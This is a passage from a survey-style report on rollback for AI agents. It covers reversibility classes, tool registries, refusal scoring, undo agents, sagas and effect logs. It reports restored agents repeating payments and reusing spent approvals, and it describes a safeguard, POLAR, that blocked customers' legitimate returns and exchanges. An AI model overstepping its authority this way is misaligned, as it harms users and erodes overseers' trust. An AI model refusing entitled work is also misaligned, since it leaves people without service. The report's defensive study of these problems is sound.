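*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the harness can always restore because it is only stored text, from the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part. Successfully restoring the agent is therefore no evidence that anything outside it has been restored.

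Restoring an agent from a snapshot can even make matters worse, because it erases the agent's record of what it did after the snapshot. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how a restored agent may treat a payment it has already made as still due, and pay again. The paper found no general mechanism that keeps snapshots consistent with effects on outside services.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, reproduced the problem with simulated services. In their main example, an agent transfers $500, a later step crashes, and the harness restores the agent to a snapshot from before the transfer. The agent makes the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank does not recognise the duplicate and the recipient ends up with $1,000. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, and none of the 10 without a restore did. The test was small, but none of the 12 agent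 frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang were interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions by their effect on the outside world:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file |
| Reversible (R) | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which someone can delete |
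| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is misleading because the class is meant for actions that change nothing. Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's address to a new value is idempotent in this sense, but it overwrites the old address.

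For a reversible action *a* with inverse *a*⁻¹, the definition is:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the effect of action *a*, the circle means that the effect on its left follows the one on its right, and id means no change. A reversible action can usually be undone with little loss, while a compensable action always leaves some loss. By definition, once an irreversible action conflicts with what the user now wants, no planner or model can fully satisfy the user. To reduce these losses, a deployer therefore has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the task.

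The reversibility ratio of a task *T* is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ(T) = (number of I and R tools) / (number of all tools)

Suppose the shop's agent can take ten kinds of action. Four only read data: searching the policies, looking up an order, opening a customer's email and checking stock. Three have exact inverses: saving a draft, tagging an order and reserving an item. Sending an email and issuing a refund are compensable, and permanently deleting a customer's account is irreversible. The ratio of read-only and exactly reversible actions to all actions is (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7.

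Zhai and colleagues tested the ratio of reversible tools on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, in which the user revised the request partway through. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. With their method for handling revisions, the average grade fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 2.92 at 0.25. However, the average for agents that knew about the revision from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the tasks with fewer reversible tools were probably harder even without a revision partway through.

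The ratio depends only on which tools the agent has, not on how it uses them. The paper uses it to conclude that a run of *n* steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs on average, or six in a 20-step run by the shop's agent. That is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. But it might look up 19 orders and send one email, or delete an account in its first step. The ratio also gives a deleted account the same weight as a misworded email. It can help a deployer compare two sets of tools, but not decide whether a particular call should go ahead.

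### Declaring reversibility for each tool

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes recording in advance, in a registry separate from the tools, how reversible each tool's effects are. Each entry gives a reversibility class and the reason for it, and can also give a compensating action and how long an undo stays possible. The class depends on who would have to restore the earlier state and whether compensation has a known, limited cost.

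| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover: needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without a person |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action with a detailed log may meet the first condition but not the other two.

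The class can also depend on a call's inputs, because previewing a file edit is harmless and making the edit is not. Any call the registry does not recognise counts as R4. A deployer can reclassify some actions as restorable by saving a copy first, but the harness must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs.

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lists 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, it lists 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. A large number of read-only tools can make a risky set of tools look safe under the formula of Zhai and colleagues. The whole registry would have a ratio of 0.68, even though it lists just 15% of the tools that change anything as restorable.

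These labels are drafts, and the evidence for them is weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Sufi agreed with the registry on only one of the 31 tools it listed as restorable. A single review by a co-author cannot establish which labels are right, but "restorable" is the hardest to justify. The software applied its rules correctly in all 738 checks, which shows only that it follows the labels.

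Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the scheme would have required approval. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs, and the scheme would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval for any action that writes would have paused 18. The difference came entirely from the scheme treating web requests as a way for data to leak out. The scheme would not have saved reviewers any work, since it would have produced 1,904 approval requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

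The most informative tests tried to undo real changes. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An undo command can also work as designed but be the wrong one to run. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the documented undo command removed a colleague's later change from the current version and left the agent's change in place.

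### Refusing actions with a low score

*Can You Undo It?* leaves most decisions about risky actions to a person. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead compute a score and have the harness refuse any call that falls below a threshold. A human curator first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step:

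- An exact inverse scores *w*, the curator's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable, or affecting someone outside the system, scores 0.

The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

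φ = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if φ, the lowest score of any step, is below 0.80. At a confidence of 0.95, compensation with a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes, while a loss of 0.20 scores 0.76 and is blocked. Taking the minimum makes sense for irreversible steps, since one is enough to prevent a full recovery. It works less well for compensation, because ten steps that each score 0.81 also pass, even though their losses add up.

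Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer service agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 runs for each combination of model, field and safeguard. POLAR raised the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. In the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two that scored highest without POLAR lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models scored lower with POLAR, one of them by 0.24.

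Even the gains may have little to do with the reversibility analysis. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers removed so many of the curator's entries that POLAR refused nearly every change. One model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full version of POLAR. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so almost any refusal may help it. The task score also does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

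In the retail results, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have every right to request. An action can be hard to reverse without being a mistake. In the approval rule p × d × L > c, reversibility lowers *L*, the loss that remains after repair, but doesn't change *p*, the probability of an error. A low score is therefore a better reason to ask someone than to refuse. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user, but they couldn't report its effect because their surviving records were too incomplete.

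### Hard cases

| Action | What people can restore or offset | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database that has a separate backup | Everything up to the last backup | Newer entries are missing, and work has stopped in the meantime |
| Deleting a database that has no separate backup | Whatever also exists elsewhere, such as in payment records | The rest is gone |
| Sending an email | A misunderstanding, by sending a correction | The recipient knows what it said |
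| Leaking a password | Future access, by changing the password | Someone may have copied data already |
| Buying a nonrefundable ticket | The travel plan, by buying another ticket | The money is gone |
| Releasing software to the public | Future downloads, by withdrawing the release | People keep the copies they have |

Whether a sent email can be undone depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, and POLAR gives them a score of 0. A correction is enough to fix a wrong delivery date, but not a patient's diagnosis sent to the wrong person. Since the tool call is the same in both cases, the class has to depend on the content and the recipient.

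Whether a ticket purchase counts as compensable or irreversible depends on how much the deployer is willing to lose. A company may accept losing a €40 train fare to a mistake, and so treat the purchase as compensable. The same company would treat a €4,000 flight as irreversible. It should set this limit before the agent buys anything, because otherwise people will be tempted to call any loss acceptable after it has happened.

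The two database rows describe the same command. Its class depends on whether a backup exists, whether the deletion would also destroy the backup, and who can access it. For instance, only PocketOS's cloud provider could access the surviving copy, so PocketOS could not reverse the deletion itself.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system around it. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. A label that marks "close tab" as reversible or irreversible without considering the browser and the page will sometimes be wrong.

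Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. An email can be stopped while it is still in an outbox, and restoring a nightly backup loses more of the day's work with each hour that passes. But many errors are irreversible as soon as they are made. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied 30 recorded runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could identify that moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself, so only prevention would have helped. In another 14 runs, the error was still repairable at the end.

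An action can become harder to undo once other people have responded to it. A software release is easy to withdraw if nobody has downloaded it, but after other developers have built it into their programs, withdrawing it may break those programs. A corrected version helps only the people who install it. The colleague's edit in the file test creates the same difficulty, because restoring the earlier state would now do new damage.

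Disclosure is the one case where none of this helps. A company can change a leaked password, pay compensation or ask the recipient to delete a file, but it cannot make anyone forget what they have read. Backups protect only against loss. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not let a deployer lower the class of a disclosure. Reading a confidential file changes nothing in the world, but the agent could reveal its contents in a later message. Once the agent has read data in a session, their software therefore treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

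### Who should assign the class

Tool developers know best what their tools do. The Model Context Protocol already lets them attach hints, such as whether a tool only reads or can destroy data, but its specification says not to trust hints from an untrusted source. The hints are also too coarse to express compensation. Among 481 tools with comparable hints, Waghmare and Sufi found 118 whose hints led to a different class from the one in the registry. Going by the hints, 20 tools would have run without approval that the registry required, and 41 would have needed approval that the registry did not require.

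A developer also cannot know whether a customer keeps separate backups or who will receive an email. The deployer does, so it should make the final decision about the class, rather than the agent. An agent that misunderstands an action will probably misjudge how to undo it too. Models can still draft labels. In POLAR, a model's draft label does not count until a curator accepts it. The curator has to check it properly, because AI suggestions can be wrong. One in Sufi's review rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its output to a file.

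If an action's label is too lenient, the agent may do lasting damage without asking anyone. If it is too strict, the agent refuses legitimate work or sends people needless requests, which can make them less attentive. The first error is usually worse for any single action, so treating unknown actions as irreversible is a sensible default, but it causes many needless requests and refusals if most actions stay unknown. Incomplete entries are also dangerous. Kang and colleagues warn that POLAR could approve a call whose entry lists an inverse but omits an irreversible effect.

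The best evidence that an action can be undone is a successful trial on a copy of the system. Dokme and colleagues checked whether 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks could be repaired. They carried out a working repair for 57, proved from the simulation's code that 15 were beyond repair, and could not tell for the remaining 57 (44%). A deployer whose agent uses other companies' services cannot read their code, so it will probably be unable to tell for a larger share of errors.

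A label should also name who will carry out the reversal, because the agent that made the mistake may be unable to do it. Dokme and colleagues ran all twelve models on two sets of tasks, giving each model a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Where a repair was known to exist, the best model fixed the error and properly finished the task in 54% of cases, and six models did so in fewer than 10%.

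## How rollback is built

Rollback depends on copies, records and cancellation rights that the deployer arranged before the agent made a mistake. Sandboxes and dry runs show an action's effect before it is carried out. A staged release then limits how far a change spreads. Snapshots and versioned storage let people return to an earlier state, and compensation offsets whatever cannot be restored.

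### Sandboxes and dry runs

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can work without affecting the live system. Suppose the shop's agent has to mark 300 old orders as closed. It can run the update on a copy of the database, and a gate can then count the changed orders. If the count is 3,000, the shop can delete the copy, and the live database is unchanged.

A sandbox works only if the agent cannot reach anything outside it. PocketOS's staging environment was separate from its live data, but a token in a file gave access to the live data. A sandbox also leaves out the people an action would affect, so a simulated payment service can check that a refund request is valid but not that the money would reach the right customer.

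In a dry run, the real program reports what a command would do without carrying it out. This takes little effort and can catch a misspelt name or a missing permission, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only after a new setting has been in use for an hour.

### Staged release with automatic reversal

In a staged release, a change first applies to a small part of the work. Software monitors a few measurements and restores the old version if any of them crosses a limit. Suppose the shop pays 2,000 refunds a day, and new code written by its agent overpays each one by €5. Using the code for every refund would cost €10,000 on the first day, compared with €100 if it were used for only 1% of refunds.

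A small first stage can miss a rare fault, however. If a fault affects a share *f* of refunds, the chance that at least one of *n* refunds shows it is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of refunds, a stage of 20 refunds has an 18% chance of including a faulty one, and a stage of 200 has an 87% chance. The shop should therefore set the length of each stage by the number of refunds as well as by time. The software must also be able to recognise a faulty refund, because a single overpayment of €5 may not push any total over its limit.

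The automatic reversal restores the code but does not recover the overpayments. It is also impossible to test a single deletion on 1% of a database first. Delaying the point at which such actions become permanent gives people a similar chance to catch mistakes. Railway's dashboard, for example, gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume.

### Snapshots and versioned storage

A snapshot saves the state of a whole system at one moment. If a company takes one snapshot a day, restoring the latest one can lose up to a day's work. Versioned storage keeps the earlier version of a file or record each time it changes. It can return a single file to the moment before the mistake, but it takes up more space and may keep personal data that the company should have deleted.

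Databases also offer transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. A program can undo a transaction exactly, but only before committing it, which makes the changes final. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a common small database. The tool committed each change before replying to the agent, so the database's rollback command could not undo the change. They could restore the old value only by saving it beforehand and writing it back.

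A restored system can also lack something that nobody thought to check. When Waghmare and Sufi undid a saved change in Git during an unfinished merge, the files came back as expected, but the markers that show a merge is under way did not. A deployer therefore needs to list what a restore must bring back and test for each item.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a rollback mechanism for agents that repair failing cloud services. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it and a third tries to repair it. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses repairs that make matters worse. Only the repair agent and the undo agent can change the system, and they cannot do so at the same time.

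STRATUS measures how bad the state *s* of the system is with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state and its severity. The repair agent can then run at most 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them. In one of the paper's illustrations, severity starts at 15, a faulty software image pushes it to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

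Severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its starting level, provided that each undo restores the exact earlier state and nobody else changes the system. The guarantee does not apply during a repair, so customers who use the service while severity is at 30 still experience the failures. It also covers only what the score measures. A repair that filled a database with wrong addresses might not set off an alert, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

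STRATUS allows only commands that it has a way to undo. It moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and refuses destructive commands that it cannot make reversible in a similar way. It records the agent's changes in a stack. The undo agent reverses these changes mechanically, starting with the latest, and does not decide which ones to reverse.

This suits Kubernetes, the widely used cloud software on which STRATUS runs. Kubernetes keeps a description of the state its operators want and continually adjusts the system to match, so putting back the old description often restores the old state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own data or has interacted with outside services.

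With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated cloud failures (69.2%) in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. In a second benchmark, ITBench, it fixed 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks because in eight of the problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting components, which cleared the simulated fault but would not clear a lasting one such as a wrong setting.

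The team also removed parts of STRATUS to see what rollback contributed in AIOpsLab:

| Version of STRATUS | Failures fixed, out of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed repair, then tries again | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Tries once | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying therefore helped little unless the agent started from a clean state. Thirteen problems are too few for an exact estimate, but the gap is large. Besides limiting damage, rollback here let a fallible agent make several attempts. The extra attempts took about eleven times as long as a single one, which matters during an outage.

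These tests measured how often STRATUS fixed the failure, not how completely the undo agent restored the system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, grades the STRATUS results two levels below reports from live use. It also points out a wider lack of independent evidence, since every live report it found came from the operator that had built the agent.

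### The saga pattern

A task that involves several companies cannot usually run as one database transaction, because each company would have to keep its records locked until the others had finished. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. Each step is small enough to succeed or fail as a whole. If step Tⱼ fails, the software compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

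T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent books a €400 flight and a €300 hotel for a trip, but the car hire booking fails. Cancelling the flight costs €50, and cancelling the hotel costs €30.

| Step | Action | Payment or refund | User's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight | €400 paid | €400 |
| T₂ | Book the hotel | €300 paid | €700 |
| T₃ | Hire the car | Fails | €700 |
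| C₂ | Cancel the hotel | €270 refunded | €430 |
| C₁ | Cancel the flight | €350 refunded | €80 |

The saga has worked as designed, but the user has lost €80 and has no trip. The user still has the confirmation emails, and so perhaps does a friend who has since booked a seat on the same flight.

Rollback undoes the latest step first because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then places an order through it, deleting the account first could leave no way to cancel the order.

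A saga also lets other people and programs read the results of an unfinished task. Between T₂ and C₂, an accounting program could record €700 of travel costs. Cancelling the hotel does not correct that entry unless C₂ includes a correction or notifies the accounting program.

For an ordinary booking website, a developer knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may book the hotel first or replace the car with a train. SagaLLM adapts the saga to this by having a language model plan the steps and their compensations before the work begins. Robust Agent Compensation, another adaptation, records the steps the agent actually takes.

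### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. After a person approves an itinerary, a language model creates an agent for each booking and a second agent that can compensate for that booking. A separate validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it, for instance that the hotel covers every night and the total stays within the budget.

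SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which. If the flight to Berlin fails, it follows these links to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer work, compensates for them and replans that part of the trip. It asks the person for a new itinerary only if it cannot find one that meets the original conditions.

In tests from March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 on four scheduling problems about a family dinner and a wedding, two of which included a disruption. The tests did not involve real or simulated bookings of the kind described above, and Chang and Geng reported mostly example schedules instead of success rates.

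In one problem, a man called Pat has collected two friends from the airport when an accident triples travel times at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already been there and left. SagaLLM keeps a record of completed steps that later planning cannot change. It can therefore apply the delay only to the rest of the drive:

new travel time = time already driven + M × time remaining

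*M* is the factor by which travel slows down. If Pat has driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey, the whole journey takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

These examples are good evidence that an agent needs a reliable record of its past actions before it repairs a plan, but weak evidence about rollback, because "compensation" here mostly meant changing a schedule and no hotel had to accept a cancellation. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but o1 also produced a workable, though less efficient, schedule.

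### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) puts recovery in a separate program that works with existing agents. Before each tool call runs, RAC records it as pending in a permanent log. It then records the result and marks the call as completed or failed.

If the car hire fails, RAC first decides whether the fault is likely to be temporary. If it is, RAC waits and tries again. If that does not work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job. Only then does RAC roll back the task:

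1. It reads the log and builds a graph of which actions depended on which.
2. It sorts the actions so that it reverses each one before the actions it depended on.
3. For each action, it finds the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
4. It takes the inputs from the log, such as the confirmation number that the airline returned, and runs the tool.
5. It tells the agent what failed and what it has reversed.

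The last step prevents the agent from continuing as if the trip were still booked. Trying alternatives first also makes financial sense. In the travel example, the user would be better off paying up to €80 more for a different car than having no trip.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each problem three times. On simulated customer service tasks from τ²-bench, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. With RAC, the success rates were 97%, 100% and 99%. SagaLLM did about as well, with 97%, 98% and 100%.

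A task also counted as a success if the system handed the customer over to a person without leaving anything half done. In telecom, RAC fully completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 2% for SagaLLM. But RAC used more tokens per task, about 176,000 compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM and 49,000 for the ordinary agent.

The team then added three tasks with failures that the instructions had not mentioned, which is closer to what happens in practice:

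| What goes wrong | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to a saga, since the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC did best, but two successes in three runs is little evidence. When the researchers repeated the task with the more advanced GPT-5.4, none of the four approaches succeeded in any run. They suspect that the model invented details. RAC usually relied on a model in these tests to identify compensating tools and their inputs, so using a better model evidently doesn't replace the need for a written list of compensations.

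The problem with SagaLLM was that each unexpected event could make it plan again. In an extra run of the task with the permanent breakdown, without the usual limits, it went through ten rounds of planning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If each had cancelled a real booking, the fees would have far exceeded the cost of the original fault. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code did not run for Perera and colleagues. They wrote to its developers, got no reply, and repaired the code themselves.

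Kang and colleagues also tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations when testing POLAR. The list raised the average task score in only seven of 18 combinations of model and field, and in retail it lowered the score for five of the six models. A mechanism for undoing actions can therefore make agents worse at ordinary tasks.

### Repeated actions after a restore

Programs usually avoid paying twice by attaching a unique identifier to each payment request, which the bank records. If the same identifier arrives again, the bank returns the first result instead of making another payment. This works for ordinary programs because they can resend exactly the same request.

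This protection did not prevent the duplicate payments that Zheng and colleagues produced in *ACRFence*, because the language model made up a new identifier after the restore. Setting a model to its least random mode does not reliably keep the identifier the same, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change what the model writes.

A survey of 12 agent frameworks found many related faults. CrewAI users reported that their agents ran twice and resent the same emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding a session cannot undo effects outside that session.

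One remedy is for the harness, rather than the model, to create the identifier, save it outside the snapshot before sending the payment, and reuse it if the agent repeats that step. This adds little delay, but the bank must support identifiers and store them long enough. The harness must also recognise the repeated step, which is difficult if the restored agent takes different steps to reach it.

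An effect log goes further by recording what the agent has done to outside systems. The harness keeps this log when it restores everything else. In the design Zheng and colleagues propose, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent tries to send $500 to the same person again, the harness returns the earlier receipt without paying. If the recipient or amount is different, the harness blocks the call until someone confirms that a new payment is intended.

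Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested this design, and the comparison could go wrong. For example, a customer owed two separate refunds of €80 might receive only one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on how agent software should pause and restart, describes a similar method in which a system called Crab gives a restored agent stored replies for the actions it has already completed, so that it does not repeat them.

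If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before it records the result, even a good log will still list the payment as "pending". The harness then has to ask the bank whether the payment went through. If a service offers no way to look up past requests, a person has to find out by other means.

A restore can also bring back one-time approvals that have already been used. An agent that has used a manager's approval to delete one customer's record may still hold that approval after a restore, with no memory of having used it. In two trials by Zheng and colleagues, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. The receiving system should keep this list, since a restore can erase the agent's copy.

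### When a compensation fails

A refund is a payment, so it can also fail or run twice. Suppose the agent cancels the hotel booking but the connection drops before the hotel replies. If the software repeats the request without an identifier, the hotel may issue the refund twice or charge a second cancellation fee. The software blog tianpan.co therefore argues that a compensation needs the same protection against repetition as the original action.

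Some compensations fail no matter how many times the software retries them, perhaps because the cancellation deadline has passed. As published, RAC's rollback procedure stops at the first failed compensation and sends the user an error. In the travel example, if the hotel refused to cancel, the user would still have both the hotel and flight bookings.

Stopping may be the right choice. If the software went on to cancel the flight, the user would lose the €300 hotel room and the €50 fee. The user might prefer to keep both bookings and take a bus instead of a car. But if the software stops, it should not only report the error but also show which bookings remain, what cancelling each would cost and how long the user has to decide.

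Withdrawing an agent's credentials is one way to stop it, but this also disables any compensating action that uses the same credentials. The program that carries out the rollback should therefore have its own credentials, limited to compensating actions.

### Several agents and the same data

In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's edits, and the same can happen in a database. In one test, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted that person's row. A check that the database matches its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

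Zheng and colleagues list a similar complaint that undoing one agent's changes in Cursor also reversed the work of unrelated agents. As more agents share a system, the latest snapshot is less likely to contain only one agent's mistakes.

**Locks.** STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent change the system at a time. Because the other agents have to wait, it also limits each repair to 20 commands. The lock applies only to its own agents, so an undo could still erase a setting change that an engineer made by hand during the repair.

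Before undoing an agent's change, a guard checks whether anyone has changed the data since. Waghmare and Sufi wrote an undo command for a database that restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. It worked when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the command changed nothing, so the newer value stayed in place. This protects later work, but a person then has to resolve the conflict. Their tests made the changes one after another, so they did not cover edits made to the row while the undo was running.

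**Dependencies.** Correcting wrong data does not correct what other agents have already done with it. If one agent enters the wrong delivery address and another prints a label from it, the label stays wrong after the address is fixed. RAC's graph can lead from the first action to the second, but only if both appear in its log. Agents on different teams may keep separate logs, and the link is then missing unless their messages carry provenance.

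RAC also reverses everything in a failed task and cannot yet reverse only part of it. Perera and colleagues reason that partial repair is unlikely to work after retries and alternatives have failed. That is plausible for a single trip but less so for a long task. If an agent has correctly updated 500 orders and then fails on one, reversing all 500 would create more work than it saves and give other agents 500 more changes to handle.

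### Systems that belong to someone else

STRATUS can undo its changes because its operator controls the whole system. An agent that books flights cannot reverse a booking on its own, because the airline decides whether it can be cancelled, what the cancellation costs and when the refund arrives.

One solution is for the agent to ask the airline, the hotel and the car hire firm to hold provisional reservations, and to confirm them only when all three companies have agreed. If no car is available, the agent lets the other reservations lapse and the user pays nothing. Database engineers use a stricter form of this, called two-phase commit, in which every system prepares a change and waits for a common instruction to make it final.

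The other companies bear the cost of a hold. An airline that holds a seat cannot sell it to anyone else, so it may allow only a short hold or charge for one. Sometimes arranging the task differently is better protection. The agent could book the car first if cars are scarce and free to cancel, or pay a little more for a refundable flight.

If neither is possible, the deployer depends on the other organisation to recover from a mistake. The deployer should find out beforehand whom to contact, how long recovery takes and whether backups exist. Crane had to find this out after his data had disappeared.

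### Naming the compensation in advance

A tool's developer can make rollback more reliable by stating which other tool reverses it. Perera and colleagues propose a field for this in tool definitions that follow the Model Context Protocol. The definition of "book flight" would name "cancel flight", and any agent that uses the tool could read it. The developer writes this once, so deployers do not have to rely on a model's guess about which tool to use.

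The name of a tool is not enough by itself. The rollback program also needs the right inputs, and the deployer needs to know the fee and the deadline. For the travel agent, the entries might look like this:

| Tool | Compensating tool | Conditions | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | None needed | Changes nothing | May act |
| Book a flight | Cancel the flight | €50 fee, within 24 hours | May act within the budget |
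| Book a hotel | Cancel the hotel | €30 fee, until the day before | May act within the budget |
| Buy a nonrefundable ticket | None exists | The money is gone | Needs explicit authorisation |
| Email the itinerary to a client | None exists | The client will have read it | Needs explicit authorisation |

If a tool has no compensating tool, its entry must show whether none is needed or none exists. RAC treats both cases as actions without side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because treating every such tool as an error would interfere with harmless ones, such as a command that displays text. But an agent could then buy the nonrefundable ticket, and RAC would treat the purchase as needing no reversal. STRATUS is safer because it refuses changes that it cannot undo, but an agent that cannot send emails would be of limited use to a travel company.

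Requiring explicit authorisation is a reasonable compromise, and two broader designs provide parts of it. Darapaneni and colleagues separate an agent's permission to use a tool from its permission to take a particular action, and want the harness to check the second when the agent acts. An agent could then have access to the ticketing tool without permission to buy a non-refundable ticket.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* adds a default for uncertain cases. An action goes ahead only if every applicable control is confirmed as satisfied, so a missing entry or a failed check stops it. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the policy engine can pause or defer it, escalate it to a person, change the request, narrow the agent's authority, or roll back an effect that has already occurred. If an agent requests a nonrefundable ticket, the engine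 could change the request to a refundable fare, or escalate it if there is none.

An entry can also become wrong when an airline changes its fees or a new version of a tool drops its cancellation function. The deployer should test each compensation regularly on a trial booking and, as soon as a test fails, treat the action as one that cannot be compensated for.

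## Whether the three are prerequisites, and how they fit together

An organisation can adopt a good practice after an agent has started work, but it has to meet a prerequisite before it hands over any authority. The argument for treating provenance, human oversight and rollback as prerequisites has four steps:

1. Some harmful actions will get past every attempt to prevent them.
2. People cannot watch every step an agent takes.
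3. People cannot assign responsibility for harm, or repair it, if they cannot trace it.
4. An agent's authority should therefore not exceed its deployer's ability to trace its actions, intervene in them and repair their effects.

### How sound the premises are

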